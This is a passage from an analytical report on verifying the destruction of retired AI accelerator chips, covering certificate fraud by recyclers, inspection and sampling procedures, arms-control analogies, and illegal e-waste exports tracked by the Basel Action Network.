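Other clients have made similar accusations. In 2015 Microsoft sued Global Electronic Recycling, a processor in Phoenix, alleging that more than 70,000 Office key cards it had hired the firm to destroy had ended up on the black market. The firm said it suspected an employee and had alerted the police, and the companies settled in 2017. Carr also reports that, according to redacted legal filings, employees at Tes-Amm in Singapore, now part of SK Tes, allegedly stole Apple devices and circuit boards. They allegedly mixed other scrap into the boxes so that the weight leaving the plant matched the weight coming in. Tes-Amm said it could not confirm or comment on client relationships and that security was paramount.

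None of these cases involved AI accelerators. That is only mildly reassuring, because large retirements of accelerators have barely begun and because stolen accelerators could be harder to detect than the devices in the two best-documented failures. The buyer in Oklahoma recognized Morgan Stanley's drives because they held its data, and Apple found its phones because they had connected to carriers' networks. A stolen accelerator holds no customer files and can run for years in a data center with no outside connection. The manufacturer might recognize a serial number in a warranty claim, but a careful buyer of stolen chips would not file one.

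An operator would therefore be most likely to discover a theft by checking its own records against the contractor's.

### How certificates fail

The cases include several different failures, and a check that would catch one could easily miss another.

| Failure | Case | Paperwork the client had | Check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong document | Morgan Stanley's data centers, 2016 | Indemnification papers described as certificates of destruction | Comparing the wording with the contract |
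| Substituted vendor | Morgan Stanley's data centers, 2016 | Papers on an unknown firm's letterhead | Calling the agreed contractor or opening its database |
| No reading by the client | Morgan Stanley's data centers, 2016 | Emails with attachments that nobody reviewed | Withholding payment until someone had read them |
| Theft by staff | GEEP Canada, 2015 to 2017 | Certificates for devices that staff had allegedly sold | Surprise audits; checking serial numbers against devices in use |
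| Mismatched identifiers | Morgan Stanley's Weehawken servers, 2017 | A true certificate with unfamiliar serial numbers | Agreeing in advance which number to record |
| No certificate | Morgan Stanley's New York City data center, 2016 | No certificates and no adequate list of the devices | Listing every device before it left |

Theft by staff is the hardest of these to detect from paperwork, because a dishonest employee can produce a certificate that looks valid. Even a full list of serial numbers doesn't solve this. If the client sends its inventory with the shipment, someone at the plant can copy all 8,000 numbers onto a certificate without looking at the modules. The client could withhold its inventory until the contractor sends its own list. The contractor would then have to scan the modules on arrival, or at least handle them, but an employee could still steal some afterwards.

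The other failures are mostly easy to prevent. In 2016, Morgan Stanley missed several chances to find the problem, any one of which would have been enough. IT Corp A stopped sending certificates and stopped updating its database, and the documents that replaced the certificates had another company's name on them. In May 2017, two months after learning of problems with the mover's record-keeping, the bank lowered the mover's risk rating from "Moderate" to "Low" in its annual review.

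Clients should also check a contractor's credentials with the body that issued them. Paben (2017), in *SERI*, reported that someone had submitted a doctored R2 certificate to try to win a contract.

### What a contractor gains by reselling

A contractor hired to shred a working accelerator can make far more by selling it. If it charged $20 to shred a module and recovered $30 worth of metal, it would earn $50 before its own costs. Selling the module would bring in about $1,900 for a 40GB A100, or 38 times as much, and $18,500 for an H100, or 370 times as much.

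A contractor would earn $400,000 for destroying 8,000 H100s at $50 a module. A dishonest one could double that by selling 22 of them, less than 0.3% of the shipment, and shredding the rest. The $50 fee is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. At $200 a module, the contractor would have to sell 100 to double its revenue.

The client pays for work that the contractor didn't do, as Morgan Stanley did for wiping. The thief may be one of the contractor's employees rather than the contractor itself. Ten stolen H100s would sell for $185,000, several years' pay for many recycling plant workers.

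Letting the contractor resell working chips reduces its temptation to sell them secretly. IT Corp A was entitled to keep 30% to 40% of the proceeds from Morgan Stanley's devices. A contractor on a 35% share would earn about $6,500 from reselling an H100 honestly, and another $12,000 if it sold the chip secretly. It could hide the sale by reporting that the chip had failed its test and been shredded. An operator can make this harder by testing every module before shipment to know which ones work.

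The risk of being caught discourages contractors from reselling hardware they were hired to destroy. A former GEEP executive told Carr that the business "imploded" after Apple's accusations, because other clients wondered whether the same thing had happened to them. If a contractor stood to lose $10 million in future business, secretly selling 100 H100s for $1.85 million would lose money on average unless the chance of getting away with it was above about 81%. The chance might well be higher than that if the client never compares serial numbers. An employee who doesn't own the business also has less to lose from its collapse.

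### Whether certified firms would have prevented these failures

The industry's explanation for the Morgan Stanley case is that the bank hired the wrong kind of company. i-SIGMA's *Updates on the Morgan Stanley Data Breach* (2022) argues that a firm with NAID AAA certification would have had rigorous rules for wiping the drives, and says that AnythingIT was not certified at the time but has been since. The head of ERI, a recycler, called the case "totally avoidable" with NAID AAA contractors and better communication, according to Business Wire. Sims (2020) said tracking by the pallet had not been enough and the bank needed to trace every unit. All three organizations benefit when clients choose certified contractors.

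The 2016 project mostly supports them. IT Corp A wiped devices and kept records while it was involved, and the losses began after Triple Crown stopped using it. The SEC doesn't say whether IT Corp A had any certification, but it was clearly a more suitable contractor. Still, hiring a competent firm protects the client only if that firm receives the equipment. Triple Crown could have dropped a NAID AAA contractor just as easily, and the bank would have noticed only if someone had been checking.

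The industry's argument is weaker for the bank's branch offices. In 2019 Morgan Stanley retired about 500 devices that stored fragments of recently used documents. In February 2020 it found that four were missing, and in a wider inventory in 2021 it couldn't locate another 38. Paben reports that a specialist contractor managed the project: Arrow Electronics, which then had a large disposition business. The SEC faulted the bank for failing to keep certificates and custody records, and without those it is hard to establish where the devices went missing.

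State investigators similarly found that adequate vendor controls and hardware inventories could have prevented both incidents (New Jersey Attorney General's Office, *Security Lapses Affected Personal Information Belonging to More than 755,000 NJ Residents*). The client is responsible for those controls and inventories, whichever contractor it hires.

GEEP is the hardest case for the industry because it was an established recycler with several certifications. Recycling Today's *GEEP headquarters achieves OHSAS 18001 certification* reports that its Barrie headquarters obtained certificates for quality, environmental management and workplace safety. Its Texas plant obtained e-Stewards certification. The Barrie certificates weren't designed to detect theft, and a random NAID AAA audit would have been more relevant. But Apple had cameras, a metal detector and its own people on site, and by its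 account the resales still continued from November 2015 to December 2017. According to Resource Recycling, SERI acknowledged in 2025 that some companies will always try to use R2 certification to "mask their true actions."

Apple's own checks eventually exposed the GEEP thefts, which supports the other half of the industry's reply. Apple had a strong reason to check, because it believed resold phones reduced demand for new ones and damaged its brand. Morgan Stanley had a legal duty to protect its customers' data and still didn't read its certificates. A data center operator scrapping accelerators with no data on them has neither reason to check. If it has already written the chips off, it may not lose any money from a theft either.

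## Whether the destruction of a chip can be verified

To verify that a particular accelerator has been destroyed, an auditor must establish whether the object is the chip on the record, whether it works, and whether anyone could repair it or reuse its parts afterwards. Putting a chip beyond repair is easy, because silicon is brittle and nobody can mend a broken die. Identifying a chip is fairly easy if it is a working H100 and hard if it has failed. Most opportunities for cheating come between the identity check and the shredder.

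### What to destroy

An order to "destroy the accelerator" could refer to the circuit board, the package soldered to it, or the die inside the package. The serial number is on the board, but nearly all the value is in the package, and a skilled technician can move a package to another board.

Chinese workshops already move chips from gaming cards to new boards. Wccftech describes a lab that tests Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 cards, removes the processor and memory chips, and solders them to boards made for AI servers. The lab has probably converted thousands of cards. Breaking the original board wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Tom's Hardware reports on a repairer who worked on a 5090 with a cracked board by resoldering the processor, replacing a memory chip and running wires across the damaged traces. Someone salvaging an H100 would have fewer parts to move, because its memory is in the same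 package as the processor, but would need a compatible board.

Taking the memory out of a package is much harder, and only one case has been reported. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in the forum thread *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?*, says Chinese companies have recovered export-controlled high-bandwidth memory by desoldering it from packages that also held a cheap processor. SemiAnalysis thinks the packages used weak, low-temperature solder to make the memory easy to remove. Nvidia has no reason to build its accelerators that way, so the case is poor evidence that anyone could remove the memory from an H100. Still, the memory is scarce and valuable, and shredding it along with the processor costs almost nothing extra.

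Newer packages contain many dies. Nvidia's B200 has two large processor dies and eight memory stacks, each with eight memory dies and a controller die, according to TechInsights (2025). That makes 74 dies in one package. An inspector doesn't need to account for all of them, because the package can't compute once both processor dies are broken. After that, only the memory remains a concern.

### What each method leaves behind

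The H100's die measures roughly 26 by 31 millimeters and each memory stack beside it is about 10 by 11, and these dimensions determine which parts could survive destruction.

| Method | What could still be usable | What an inspector can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling or punching | Whatever the tool misses, including the memory stacks | Serial number and position of the hole |
| Crushing or bending | The whole package, if the die doesn't crack | Serial number; the die, after someone removes the heat sink |
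| Shredding to 19 mm | Some memory stacks and small chips | Type of material |
| Shredding to 9.5 mm | Small parts, such as the firmware chip | Type of material |
| Disintegrating to 2 mm | Nothing | Type of material |
| Smelting | Nothing | Metal content |

The three shred sizes come from data security. The shredder maker SEM recommends 19 millimeters for hard drives with sensitive information, 9.5 for sensitive solid-state media, and 2 for secret information. In its list of approved solid-state disintegrators, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) also requires machines to reduce any storage device to pieces no more than 2 millimeters along the edge. Seven of the nine models still in production can take circuit boards, but the list doesn't mention accelerators.

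Destroying data requires small pieces because a fragment of a memory chip may still hold readable information. A processor needs only a single break, since its fragments can't compute anything. A 19-millimeter shredder would normally break every H100 die because the die is wider than the strip. Shredding to 2 millimeters would cut the die into at least 200 pieces, which is more than needed to ruin it but saves an inspector from searching the debris for intact parts.

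Data rules can also be far too weak for this purpose. NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) accepts an hour without power as sufficient to sanitize dynamic memory, the kind in an accelerator's memory stacks. An H100 unplugged for an hour would therefore need no further treatment for the data in its main memory, but it would still work. For other solid-state devices, the manual calls for disintegration or incineration above 500°C. Silicon melts at about 1,414°C, so a die could come out of the incinerator in one piece. The heat would very probably have ruined its wiring, but an inspector couldn't tell that by looking.

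Anyone writing a rule for accelerators would have no published size to copy. The final version of the federal sanitization guide doesn't help, because Chandramouli and Hibbard dropped most details of individual techniques and instead refer readers to NSA specifications, the engineering standard IEEE 2883 or another approved standard.

Fine shredding also destroys evidence. The NSA tells its staff to remove labels before destroying a device, to process devices in bulk where feasible, and to mix the debris. Those instructions help protect secrets, but they make it impossible to match the residue to a particular chip. For accelerators, it would be better to punch a hole through the die first, check the damaged module against the list while its serial number is still readable, and then shred it.

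Smelting is the most thorough method and the hardest to supervise. A copper smelter usually receives scrap from many sources, often after several firms have handled it. The smelter can measure how much copper and gold a batch contained, but not how many accelerators.

### A procedure from the rack to the shredder

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers what would happen if an owner falsely reported that it had melted its chips. He suggests "elimination inspections," in which inspectors attend the destruction and leave surveillance equipment running when they aren't there. He offers this as a hypothetical design to show that verification is possible, not as a policy recommendation, and doesn't go into the details. Adding attestation and ordinary disposition practice to his outline gives a procedure like this:

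1. While the servers are still running, the operator hands over each module's serial number and electronic ID. The inspector has every chip prove its identity by attestation and run a short calculation. A dummy server or a module with a forged label fails this check.
2. Technicians remove the modules, and the inspector scans them against the list. The inspector also has the heat sinks taken off a random sample, which exposes boards with no chip on them.
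3. The inspector packs the modules in crates and closes them with numbered seals. Anyone who opens a crate on the road has to break or forge a seal.
4. At the plant, the inspector checks the seals, counts the modules again and powers up a random sample in a test server. This can reveal a swap that the seals didn't.
5. A worker punches a hole through each die and feeds the module into the shredder while the inspector watches. The inspector looks inside the machine before and after. Staff then have no chance to put good modules aside, as GEEP's employees allegedly did with Apple's devices.
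6. The contractor weighs the modules going in and the fragments coming out. A large shortfall means that something left after the count.
7. The contractor keeps the residue under seal until the inspector closes the record. If someone disputes the result, a laboratory can check that the fragments include pieces of accelerator dies.

If the contractor brings a shredder to the data center, nobody has to seal or transport working chips. Contractors already shred hard drives on site.

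The check on running chips matters because people have allegedly faked the physical evidence that inspectors would otherwise rely on. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet, examine stickers for tampering, and test whether the equipment runs. They would screen with serial numbers and confirm with attestation.

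A dummy might still pass by forwarding the inspector's attestation request over the internet to the real chip in another country and returning that chip's signed answer. The inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the server from outside networks and plugging a laptop directly into it.

An attacker who extracted a chip's private key wouldn't need the real chip. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main security problem for checking locations remotely, and it is also a problem for verifying destruction. Baker and colleagues expect people to be able to get around on-chip checks until researchers make substantial progress. Both groups have hostile governments in mind, though. A recycling plant worker who wants to steal ten modules is very unlikely to be able to extract a key.

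Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, distinguishes between commercial, non-state and government adversaries, and argues that the standard should be evidence of tampering, not absolute protection against it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) takes this approach. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how its inspectors check seals during visits to see whether anyone has moved or used nuclear material. By the same standard, a seal on a crate of accelerators would be adequate if it reliably showed that someone had opened the crate, even if it couldn't stop them.

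Sending an inspector to every shredding run would be expensive, so some inspectors would have to watch by video. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could replace a live feed with an AI-generated one. For data center inspections, they recommend using cameras authenticated by a built-in certificate, placing each camera within view of another, and having auditors ask staff to do unscripted things, such as holding up a code. They also mention a system used in nuclear inspections that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items. These methods could all work at a shredder, which is smaller and simpler to monitor than a data center.

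Weighing can confirm that most of the load went through the shredder, but not that the boards still had their chips. An H100's die weighs about 1.5 grams, so all 8,000 dies in a 16-tonne load would weigh 12 kilograms, less than the error of a scale accurate to 0.1%.

Baker also suggests making owners store chips until they are unusable or obsolete, as an alternative to supervised destruction. This would be simple to enforce but slow. Six-year-old A100s still sell for far more than their scrap value, while the 16GB V100 from 2017 is now almost worthless. A chip might therefore need to stay in a guarded warehouse for most of a decade.

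### Chips that can't identify themselves

A dead chip can't produce a cryptographic signature to prove which chip it is. A thief could therefore keep a working H100, claim that it had failed, put its label on a dead module, and send that module to the shredder.

Fraud of this kind is already common in the market for gaming cards. Tom's Hardware reports that an eBay seller had a $4,000 RTX 5090 returned with the processor and memory missing. In an earlier case, a repair shop found the same parts missing from a card that looked intact apart from a stripped screw, so nobody could have noticed without taking it apart. Markings on the chip aren't reliable either. According to Tom's Hardware, a repairer in China received cards sold as RTX 4090s that were older 3080s and 3090s, engraved to match the newer model.

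An inspector can find a stripped board by removing the heat sink or taking an X-ray. It is much harder to show that a dead H100 is the one listed in the record. The best evidence is a short gap between when the chip last proved its identity and when someone sealed it in a crate. If operators had their chips prove their identity every day, the log would show when each one failed, and staff could seal the module that day. If a chip passed this check on Monday but arrived at the plant dead on Thursday, the days in between would need an explanation.

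The number of failures also limits how much a thief could hide. At the replacement rates researchers have estimated, a cluster of 8,000 modules would have between 36 and 400 failures a year, few enough for an inspector to open every dead module.

A100s have no signing key, so an inspector can't prove which chip a module is, even if it works. For working chips, though, a performance test can serve much of the purpose of an identity test. An inspector can run a test calculation to confirm that a module performs like an A100, which would reveal a substitute that was dead or a cheaper model. A thief gains nothing by swapping one working A100 for another, because the same number of working chips still goes into the shredder. Such a swap would still lead the registry to close the wrong record, and the owner of the other chip would eventually have to explain where it was.

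The most difficult case is an A100 that has already failed, because it has no key and can't run a test. The inspector can only confirm that the package contains a die of the right size and rely on the operator's records for the rest.

### How many chips to check

Software can test thousands of running chips in a short time. Opening modules takes labor, so an inspector would open a random sample. The chance of finding at least one bad module is

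P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

where f is the share of modules that are missing or fake and n is the number the inspector checks. Each random check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a good module, so (1 − f)^n is the probability that all n are good. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of catching at least one that isn't.

If 5% of the declared chips are missing, an inspector who checks 59 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 59 are present is 0.95^59, or a little under 5%. If 1% are missing, the inspector needs 299 checks for the same chance.

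| Share missing or fake | Number in a load of 8,000 | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks if each one catches only half of the fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 80 | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The size of the load hardly affects the first two rows. A load of 80,000 with 5% missing would also need 59 checks. The formula assumes that the inspector might pick the same module twice. Without repeats, the inspector needs slightly fewer checks, and the difference grows when very few modules are missing. With eight missing from 8,000, about 2,500 checks would be enough. With only one missing, the inspector would have to check 7,600.

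The last column allows for imperfect checks. If an inspector recognizes a fake only half of the time, the effective share of fakes is half as large, and the number of checks needed roughly doubles. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* applies similar reasoning to detecting a banned training run from data saved on the chips. He multiplies the chance that a sampled chip took part in the run by the chance that it kept any evidence.

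*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) shows the same effect in its calculation of how many inspections are needed to find small clusters hidden at other organizations' sites. For a secret training run of 10^27 operations on clusters of 16 chips, inspectors need 267 visits a year if a visit to the right site always succeeds, and 534 if it succeeds half of the time. The increase is steeper when there are very few sites to find, because inspectors have to search the same places repeatedly. With 2,048 chips at each site and a run of 10^26 operations, the same drop in the success rate raises the number of visits from 329 to 1,525. Inspectors at a shredder should likewise try to make each check more reliable, not just do more checks.

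Sampling is much better at catching large diversions than small thefts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that random audits will be enough to find evidence of diversion, because a data center capable of training a leading AI system needs a great many chips. That is reasonable when thousands of chips are diverted. But if a contractor secretly sold 22 of 8,000 H100s, enough to double its fee, an inspector would need around 1,000 checks for a 95% chance of detecting the theft. At $50 each, those checks would cost $50,000, about an eighth of what the stolen chips would sell for. A smaller sample might still deter many thieves, since 59 checks would give a 45% chance of catching someone who took 1% of the chips.

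These probabilities apply only if the inspector chooses the sample. An owner who picks the 59 modules will pick good ones, and the chance of finding a problem falls to zero however many are missing elsewhere. An owner who learns the selection in advance can hide missing modules nearly as well by borrowing genuine ones for the inspection.

The inspector also has to see the modules before they go into the shredder. Afterwards, the inspector has no serial numbers to choose from and can't tell how many modules a bag of fragments came from. Sampling the debris would only establish that the contractor had shredded some accelerators.

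An owner could also evade inspection by claiming that the module the inspector asked for had already been shredded. Baker raises a similar problem with chips that a storage site claims to have just shipped, and proposes a minimum holding period, modeled on an IAEA arrangement. The operator would submit the full list, keep every module on site for, say, a week, and only then learn which ones the inspector wanted to see. The inspector should also mark each module after checking it, or the owner could present the same good ones again in the next load.

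### Missiles, warheads, surplus equipment and guns

Governments have verified the destruction of far more dangerous things than accelerators. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated an entire class of missiles within three years. Each side's inspectors watched the other burn, blow up or crush its missiles at declared sites. Baker quotes a US intelligence statement that the two countries eliminated more than 2,600 missiles.

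START I, a treaty on long-range weapons signed in 1991, required the owner of a retired bomber to cut it into pieces and leave them in the open for 90 days so that the other side's satellites could see them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that the treaty also allowed continuous monitoring of certain facilities.

Both treaties had to specify which parts had to be destroyed. The INF Treaty let the owner remove a missile's nuclear warhead and guidance system before destroying the rest, because its purpose was to eliminate missiles, not warheads. Under START I, according to Baker, Russia complained in 2001 that the United States hadn't destroyed enough of the stages of one type of missile. An accelerator rule that didn't distinguish between the board, the package and the die would invite the same dispute.

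Inspectors would have to verify the destruction of far more chips than missiles. If operators retire 8 million accelerators a year by 2030, they will retire about 2,600 every three hours. Inspectors could not give each one the attention they gave a missile, and satellites cannot see something as small as a chip. But a hidden H100 poses very little danger on its own, unlike a hidden missile, which can destroy a city. A system for chips can therefore tolerate some losses and rely on sampling.

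Baker writes that for years the IAEA's inspections concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Similarly, even a well-run inspection at a shredder would reveal nothing about accelerators that were never declared.

Nuclear warheads are a closer comparison for the problem of confirming that an object is what its owner claims. No treaty has yet required inspectors to verify the dismantling of warheads, partly because a country could present a convincing fake and keep the real one. To detect a fake, inspectors would need to measure the object's radiation closely, but those measurements could reveal how to build the weapon. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would take the measurements and display only a pass or a fail. Accelerators avoid most of this difficulty. Nvidia sells the H100 commercially, so an inspector can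 open one, weigh it and compare it with one known to be genuine without learning a state secret. Unlike a warhead, a working H100 can also identify itself with a cryptographic signature.

The US Defense Department has the most relevant experience with large quantities of small items. It gives each type of surplus equipment a demilitarization code that specifies how much of it to destroy. Some codes require staff to destroy the whole item beyond repair, and others only its key parts. The code for goods on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced accelerators, requires staff outside the United States to mutilate the goods to the point of scrap. These rules apply only to the department's own property, but a regulator could assign a similar code to each chip model. For example, it might require a broken die and a witness for an H100, but neither for a V100.

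Good rules haven't always kept sensitive military equipment off the market. In 2006, undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, bought surplus that the Defense Department should have destroyed or kept, including 12 microcircuits used in F-14 fighter jets. A destruction procedure works only if staff send it the right items, and small electronic parts are easy to missort.

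The disposal of police guns shows the risk of defining destruction too narrowly. US federal law treats the frame or receiver, the part that carries the serial number, as the firearm. In December 2023 the New York Times reported that police departments had been giving unwanted guns to companies such as GunBusters, in Missouri, which offered to destroy them for free. The company destroyed the frame or receiver and sold the remaining parts as kits. A buyer could make a working gun by adding a new frame or receiver. The police could truthfully say they had sent the guns for destruction, and the company had destroyed them under the legal definition.

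An accelerator's serial number is on the circuit board, which is the cheapest part to replace. If a rule required destroying only the numbered part, a contractor could shred the board, record the accelerator as destroyed, and sell the package containing the chip for reuse.

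## Where exported electronic scrap goes

A contractor that shreds an accelerator has to sell the fragments, and most of the large smelters that buy circuit board scrap are outside the United States. A dishonest contractor could instead export the accelerator intact and call it scrap. Recyclers often promise customers that their material stays in the country or goes only to approved plants. The Basel Action Network, the campaign group behind the e-Stewards standard, has tested those promises for more than a decade, first with hidden trackers and later also with shipping records.

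### Trackers in old monitors and printers

According to *Scam Recycling* (Hopson and Puckett, 2016), the network's researchers hid trackers in 205 broken devices between July 2014 and February 2016. The devices were 76 monitors with cathode ray tubes, 72 flat-screen monitors with mercury lamps, and 57 printers. The researchers took 152 of them to recyclers and 53 to charity shops and retailers, as ordinary customers would. The trackers reported for 98 days on average. Those that stopped early had probably gone through a crusher or shredder.

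Sixty-nine devices, or 34%, left the country.

| Last reported location | Devices |
|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 37 |
| Mainland China | 11 |
| Taiwan | 5 |
| Pakistan | 4 |
| Mexico | 3 |
| Canada | 2 |
| Thailand | 2 |
| Cambodia, Dominican Republic, Kenya, Togo, United Arab Emirates | 1 each |

In Hong Kong, the signals led to 48 junkyards, where workers typically smashed printers and screens to separate the materials. Hopson and Puckett believe 66 of the 69 shipments probably broke the importing countries' laws.

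The 34% figure doesn't apply to all discarded electronics. Hopson and Puckett warn against drawing broad conclusions from a small sample, and the network had chosen types of equipment that recyclers may be especially likely to export. The export rate was 53% for flat screens and 18% for cathode ray tubes. Flat screens are lighter to ship, and few US plants could process them properly. Accelerators differ from flat screens because a recycler can sell their circuit boards at a profit, whereas safely removing a screen's mercury lamp costs money.

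The study is more useful for showing how equipment moves between firms. Researchers left three of the devices at Midwestern Goodwill charity shops that collected old computers in a program with Dell. The devices traveled through Groveport, Ohio, to Golden Valley Trading in Chino, California, which apparently exported them to Asia. Dell and Goodwill both had policies against sending electronic waste to developing countries. The export chains included 72 companies with websites, and at least 18 of them told customers they handled electronics only within the United States.

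Certification made less difference than a customer might expect. Of the 61 devices that went directly to recyclers and were later exported, 26 had first gone to a certified firm.

| Certification of the first recycler | Devices received | Later exported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 35 | 37% |
| R2 | 48 | 23 | 48% |
| e-Stewards | 10 | 3 | 30% |

One firm held both certificates, so its device appears in two rows. The network runs e-Stewards and has long criticized R2, so it benefits from this ranking. The numbers only weakly support the ranking. If R2 firms and uncertified firms exported at the same rate, a gap this large would appear in about one study in five. Counting each recycler once widens the gap to 56% against 38%, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 17. The e-Stewards row has only ten devices, so one more export would have raised its share to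 40%.

The recycler that first receives a device is often not the firm that exports it. The network identified 27 firms as the last US holder of an exported device. Seventeen had no certification, nine had R2 certification and one had e-Stewards certification.

In *BAN's tracking project missed opportunities to advance industry*, Elmore (2016), who worked for the recycler CyclePoint, accused the network of misapplying the scientific method. Tracking data can also conflict with a recycler's records. One monitor that was left with Windfield Alloy, an e-Stewards firm, ended up in China. Windfield produced evidence that it had sent its monitors of that type to another e-Stewards recycler, which had detailed records of processing the glass itself. The network was still investigating when it published the study.

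In a follow-up reported by YubaNet (2017), the network found 16 more exports involving seven companies. Staub (2019) reports in *BAN turns focus to European exports* that the network also planted more than 300 devices in the European Union, and only 3.5% went to developing countries. The US figure was 31%. European law forbids most exports of hazardous waste to poorer countries, which may explain part of the difference, though the mix of devices could matter too.

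### The Total Reclaim prosecution

Total Reclaim, a large Seattle recycler, was the only e-Stewards firm among the apparent exporters. Trackers showed two flat screens going from its sites to Hong Kong and a tube monitor to Mexico. The company admitted violating the standard and apologized, and the network withdrew the company's certificate for at least two years.

The trackers had exposed only a small part of the company's exports. Waste360's *Total Reclaim Owners Sentenced in E-waste Scam* reports that the company shipped over 3,600 tonnes of flat screens to Hong Kong from 2008 to 2015 and falsified its records to hide this. Its owners, Craig Lorch and Jeff Zirkle, pleaded guilty to a federal charge of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, according to JD Supra. Prosecutors could bring that charge because the owners had promised customers safe recycling and not provided it. In April 2019 a judge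 sentenced each of them to 28 months in prison and ordered them to pay more than $945,000 in restitution (Staub, 2019, *Details on Total Reclaim prison sentences*).

### Ten brokers and 10,000 containers

The Basel Action Network published a larger investigation in October 2025, summarized in *Following the Smoke* (2025). The network names ten US companies, which it calls brokers because it believes they mostly pack and ship equipment instead of recycling it. It estimates that they exported more than 10,000 containers of possible electronic waste, worth over $1 billion, from January 2023 to February 2025. The containers held about 169,000 tonnes, and most went through ports in California and Texas to Malaysia, according to Resource Recycling.

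Researchers began with commercial databases of bills of lading, the shipping documents that list the sender, the recipient and the declared goods. They watched staff load containers at some of the companies' yards, then matched the container numbers to arrivals at Malaysian ports. They also hid trackers in equipment, including devices they handed in through the retailer Best Buy's take-back program. Some of those later appeared in shipments involving EDM, one of the ten companies. The researchers alerted foreign officials to suspicious containers, in some cases before the ships arrived.

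| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Bills of lading and customs data | Sender, recipient, route, weight and declared goods | Whether the declaration is true |
| Watching a yard | Which containers a company loaded | What is in containers nobody saw being packed |
| A tracker | The route of one device | What else was in the container |
| Opening a container | Its contents | What is in the containers nobody opened |

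The Basel Action Network's estimate of 10,000 containers comes mainly from trade records, so its accuracy depends on whether the network judged the containers' contents correctly. Exporters often declared the goods as scrap metal, unwrought aluminum or new electronics. Ghosal (2025), in *The U.S is drowning Southeast Asia in a 'hidden tsunami'*, reports that the network considers those descriptions highly unlikely given how the companies describe their businesses. But a company that dismantles computers does produce scrap aluminum. The network acknowledges in its *Operation Can Opener FAQ* that the only way to be sure is to open the containers. In 2022, for example, Malaysian officials opened several containers of plastic waste after one of the network's alerts, found the plastic acceptable and released the shipment.

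Other alerts were right. The network says its information led Malaysia to seize 106 containers of illegal electronic waste in June 2024, and 329 in total by March 2025. The seizures confirm a substantial illegal trade, but they don't show what share of the 10,000 containers held waste, because the network doesn't say how many containers it flagged in the same period.

The national estimate is even weaker, because about four-fifths of it comes from companies the network didn't name. The network puts total US exports at about 2,000 containers a month, but the ten companies it named ship fewer than 400 on average.

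### What the companies and certifiers replied

Semsotai told the Associated Press that it exports only working components for reuse and accused the network of bias. According to the Daily Herald, PPM Recycling said its warehouses ship only aluminum and other non-iron metals to Malaysia under accurate trade codes, and that the network had exaggerated the volumes. Greenland Resource said it was reviewing the allegations. Corporate eWaste Solutions said it follows strict environmental standards but that some details of where and how it handles materials are industrial secrets. The other six didn't respond to requests for comment.

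Semsotai's reply is the most relevant to accelerators. If Semsotai's description is accurate, its shipments may not count as waste, but a working component could need an export license. Opening a few containers would be an easy way to test PPM's reply.

Eight of the ten companies hold R2v3 certificates for at least one site. Mike Easterbrook, chief of global standards at SERI, which owns the R2 standard, told Resource Recycling that the last certified facility must verify where the material goes until final disposition. He said SERI would treat the network's findings as a tip and act where appropriate. Best Buy says it requires certification and regularly audits its recyclers and their downstream vendors. California's hazardous waste regulator confirmed it was reviewing the findings but hadn't announced any action against exporters. The network doesn't accuse the ten companies of specific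 crimes.

Two companies in the new study, Attan Recycling and IQA Metals, had also appeared in the 2016 tracker study, when neither held a certificate. IQA obtained R2 certification a few months after handling a printer that went to Hong Kong. A third company, GEM Iron and Metal, had recently won a US Defense Logistics Agency contract to process sensitive military electronics.

### Malaysia's import ban

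Malaysia banned all imports of electronic waste in 2026. An enforcement task force announced the ban on February 4 (Bernama, *E-Waste Imports Fully Banned Effective Today*, 2026), and the customs order took effect on April 1 (Malay Mail, 2026). The ban removed the environment department's power to exempt some imports (*Malaysia bans e-waste imports*, 2026).

Enforcing Malaysia's import ban is harder. Between late January and July 7, a joint operation inspected 685 containers, according to Reccessary's *Malaysia clamps down on toxic trade with total e-waste import ban*. Malaysia sent back 143 containers holding 3,057 tonnes of electronic waste and planned to return another 531, some of them left over from earlier operations. Port Klang alone handled the equivalent of about 3.2 million large containers between January and May. Even if all 685 inspections took place there, that would be about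 one container in every 4,700.

On July 7, a container declared as tin ore caught fire after ship workers unloaded it at Port Klang, and firefighters found electronic waste inside. Jim Puckett, the network's founder, says the trade is moving to the United Arab Emirates, India, Pakistan, Indonesia and the Philippines. He also suspects that brokers now send some containers to South Korea or Singapore first, so that their origin looks less suspicious when they reach Malaysia.

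The trade has also shifted after earlier import restrictions. When mainland China began enforcing its own ban more strictly, Hong Kong became the main destination in the tracker study. After China announced wider restrictions on foreign waste in 2017, many Chinese businesses moved their operations to Southeast Asia.

### International rules on electronic waste

The Basel Convention is a treaty that regulates international shipments of waste. Before 2025, its controls on electronic waste covered only hazardous material. Since January 1, 2025, they have covered nearly all electronic waste, including separate components and shredded fragments. According to the convention's official questions and answers, entry A1181 covers hazardous electronic waste, such as circuit boards with enough lead to be dangerous, and entry Y49 covers the rest.

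Both categories require prior informed consent:

1. The exporting country notifies the importing country, and any country the shipment will pass through, in writing.
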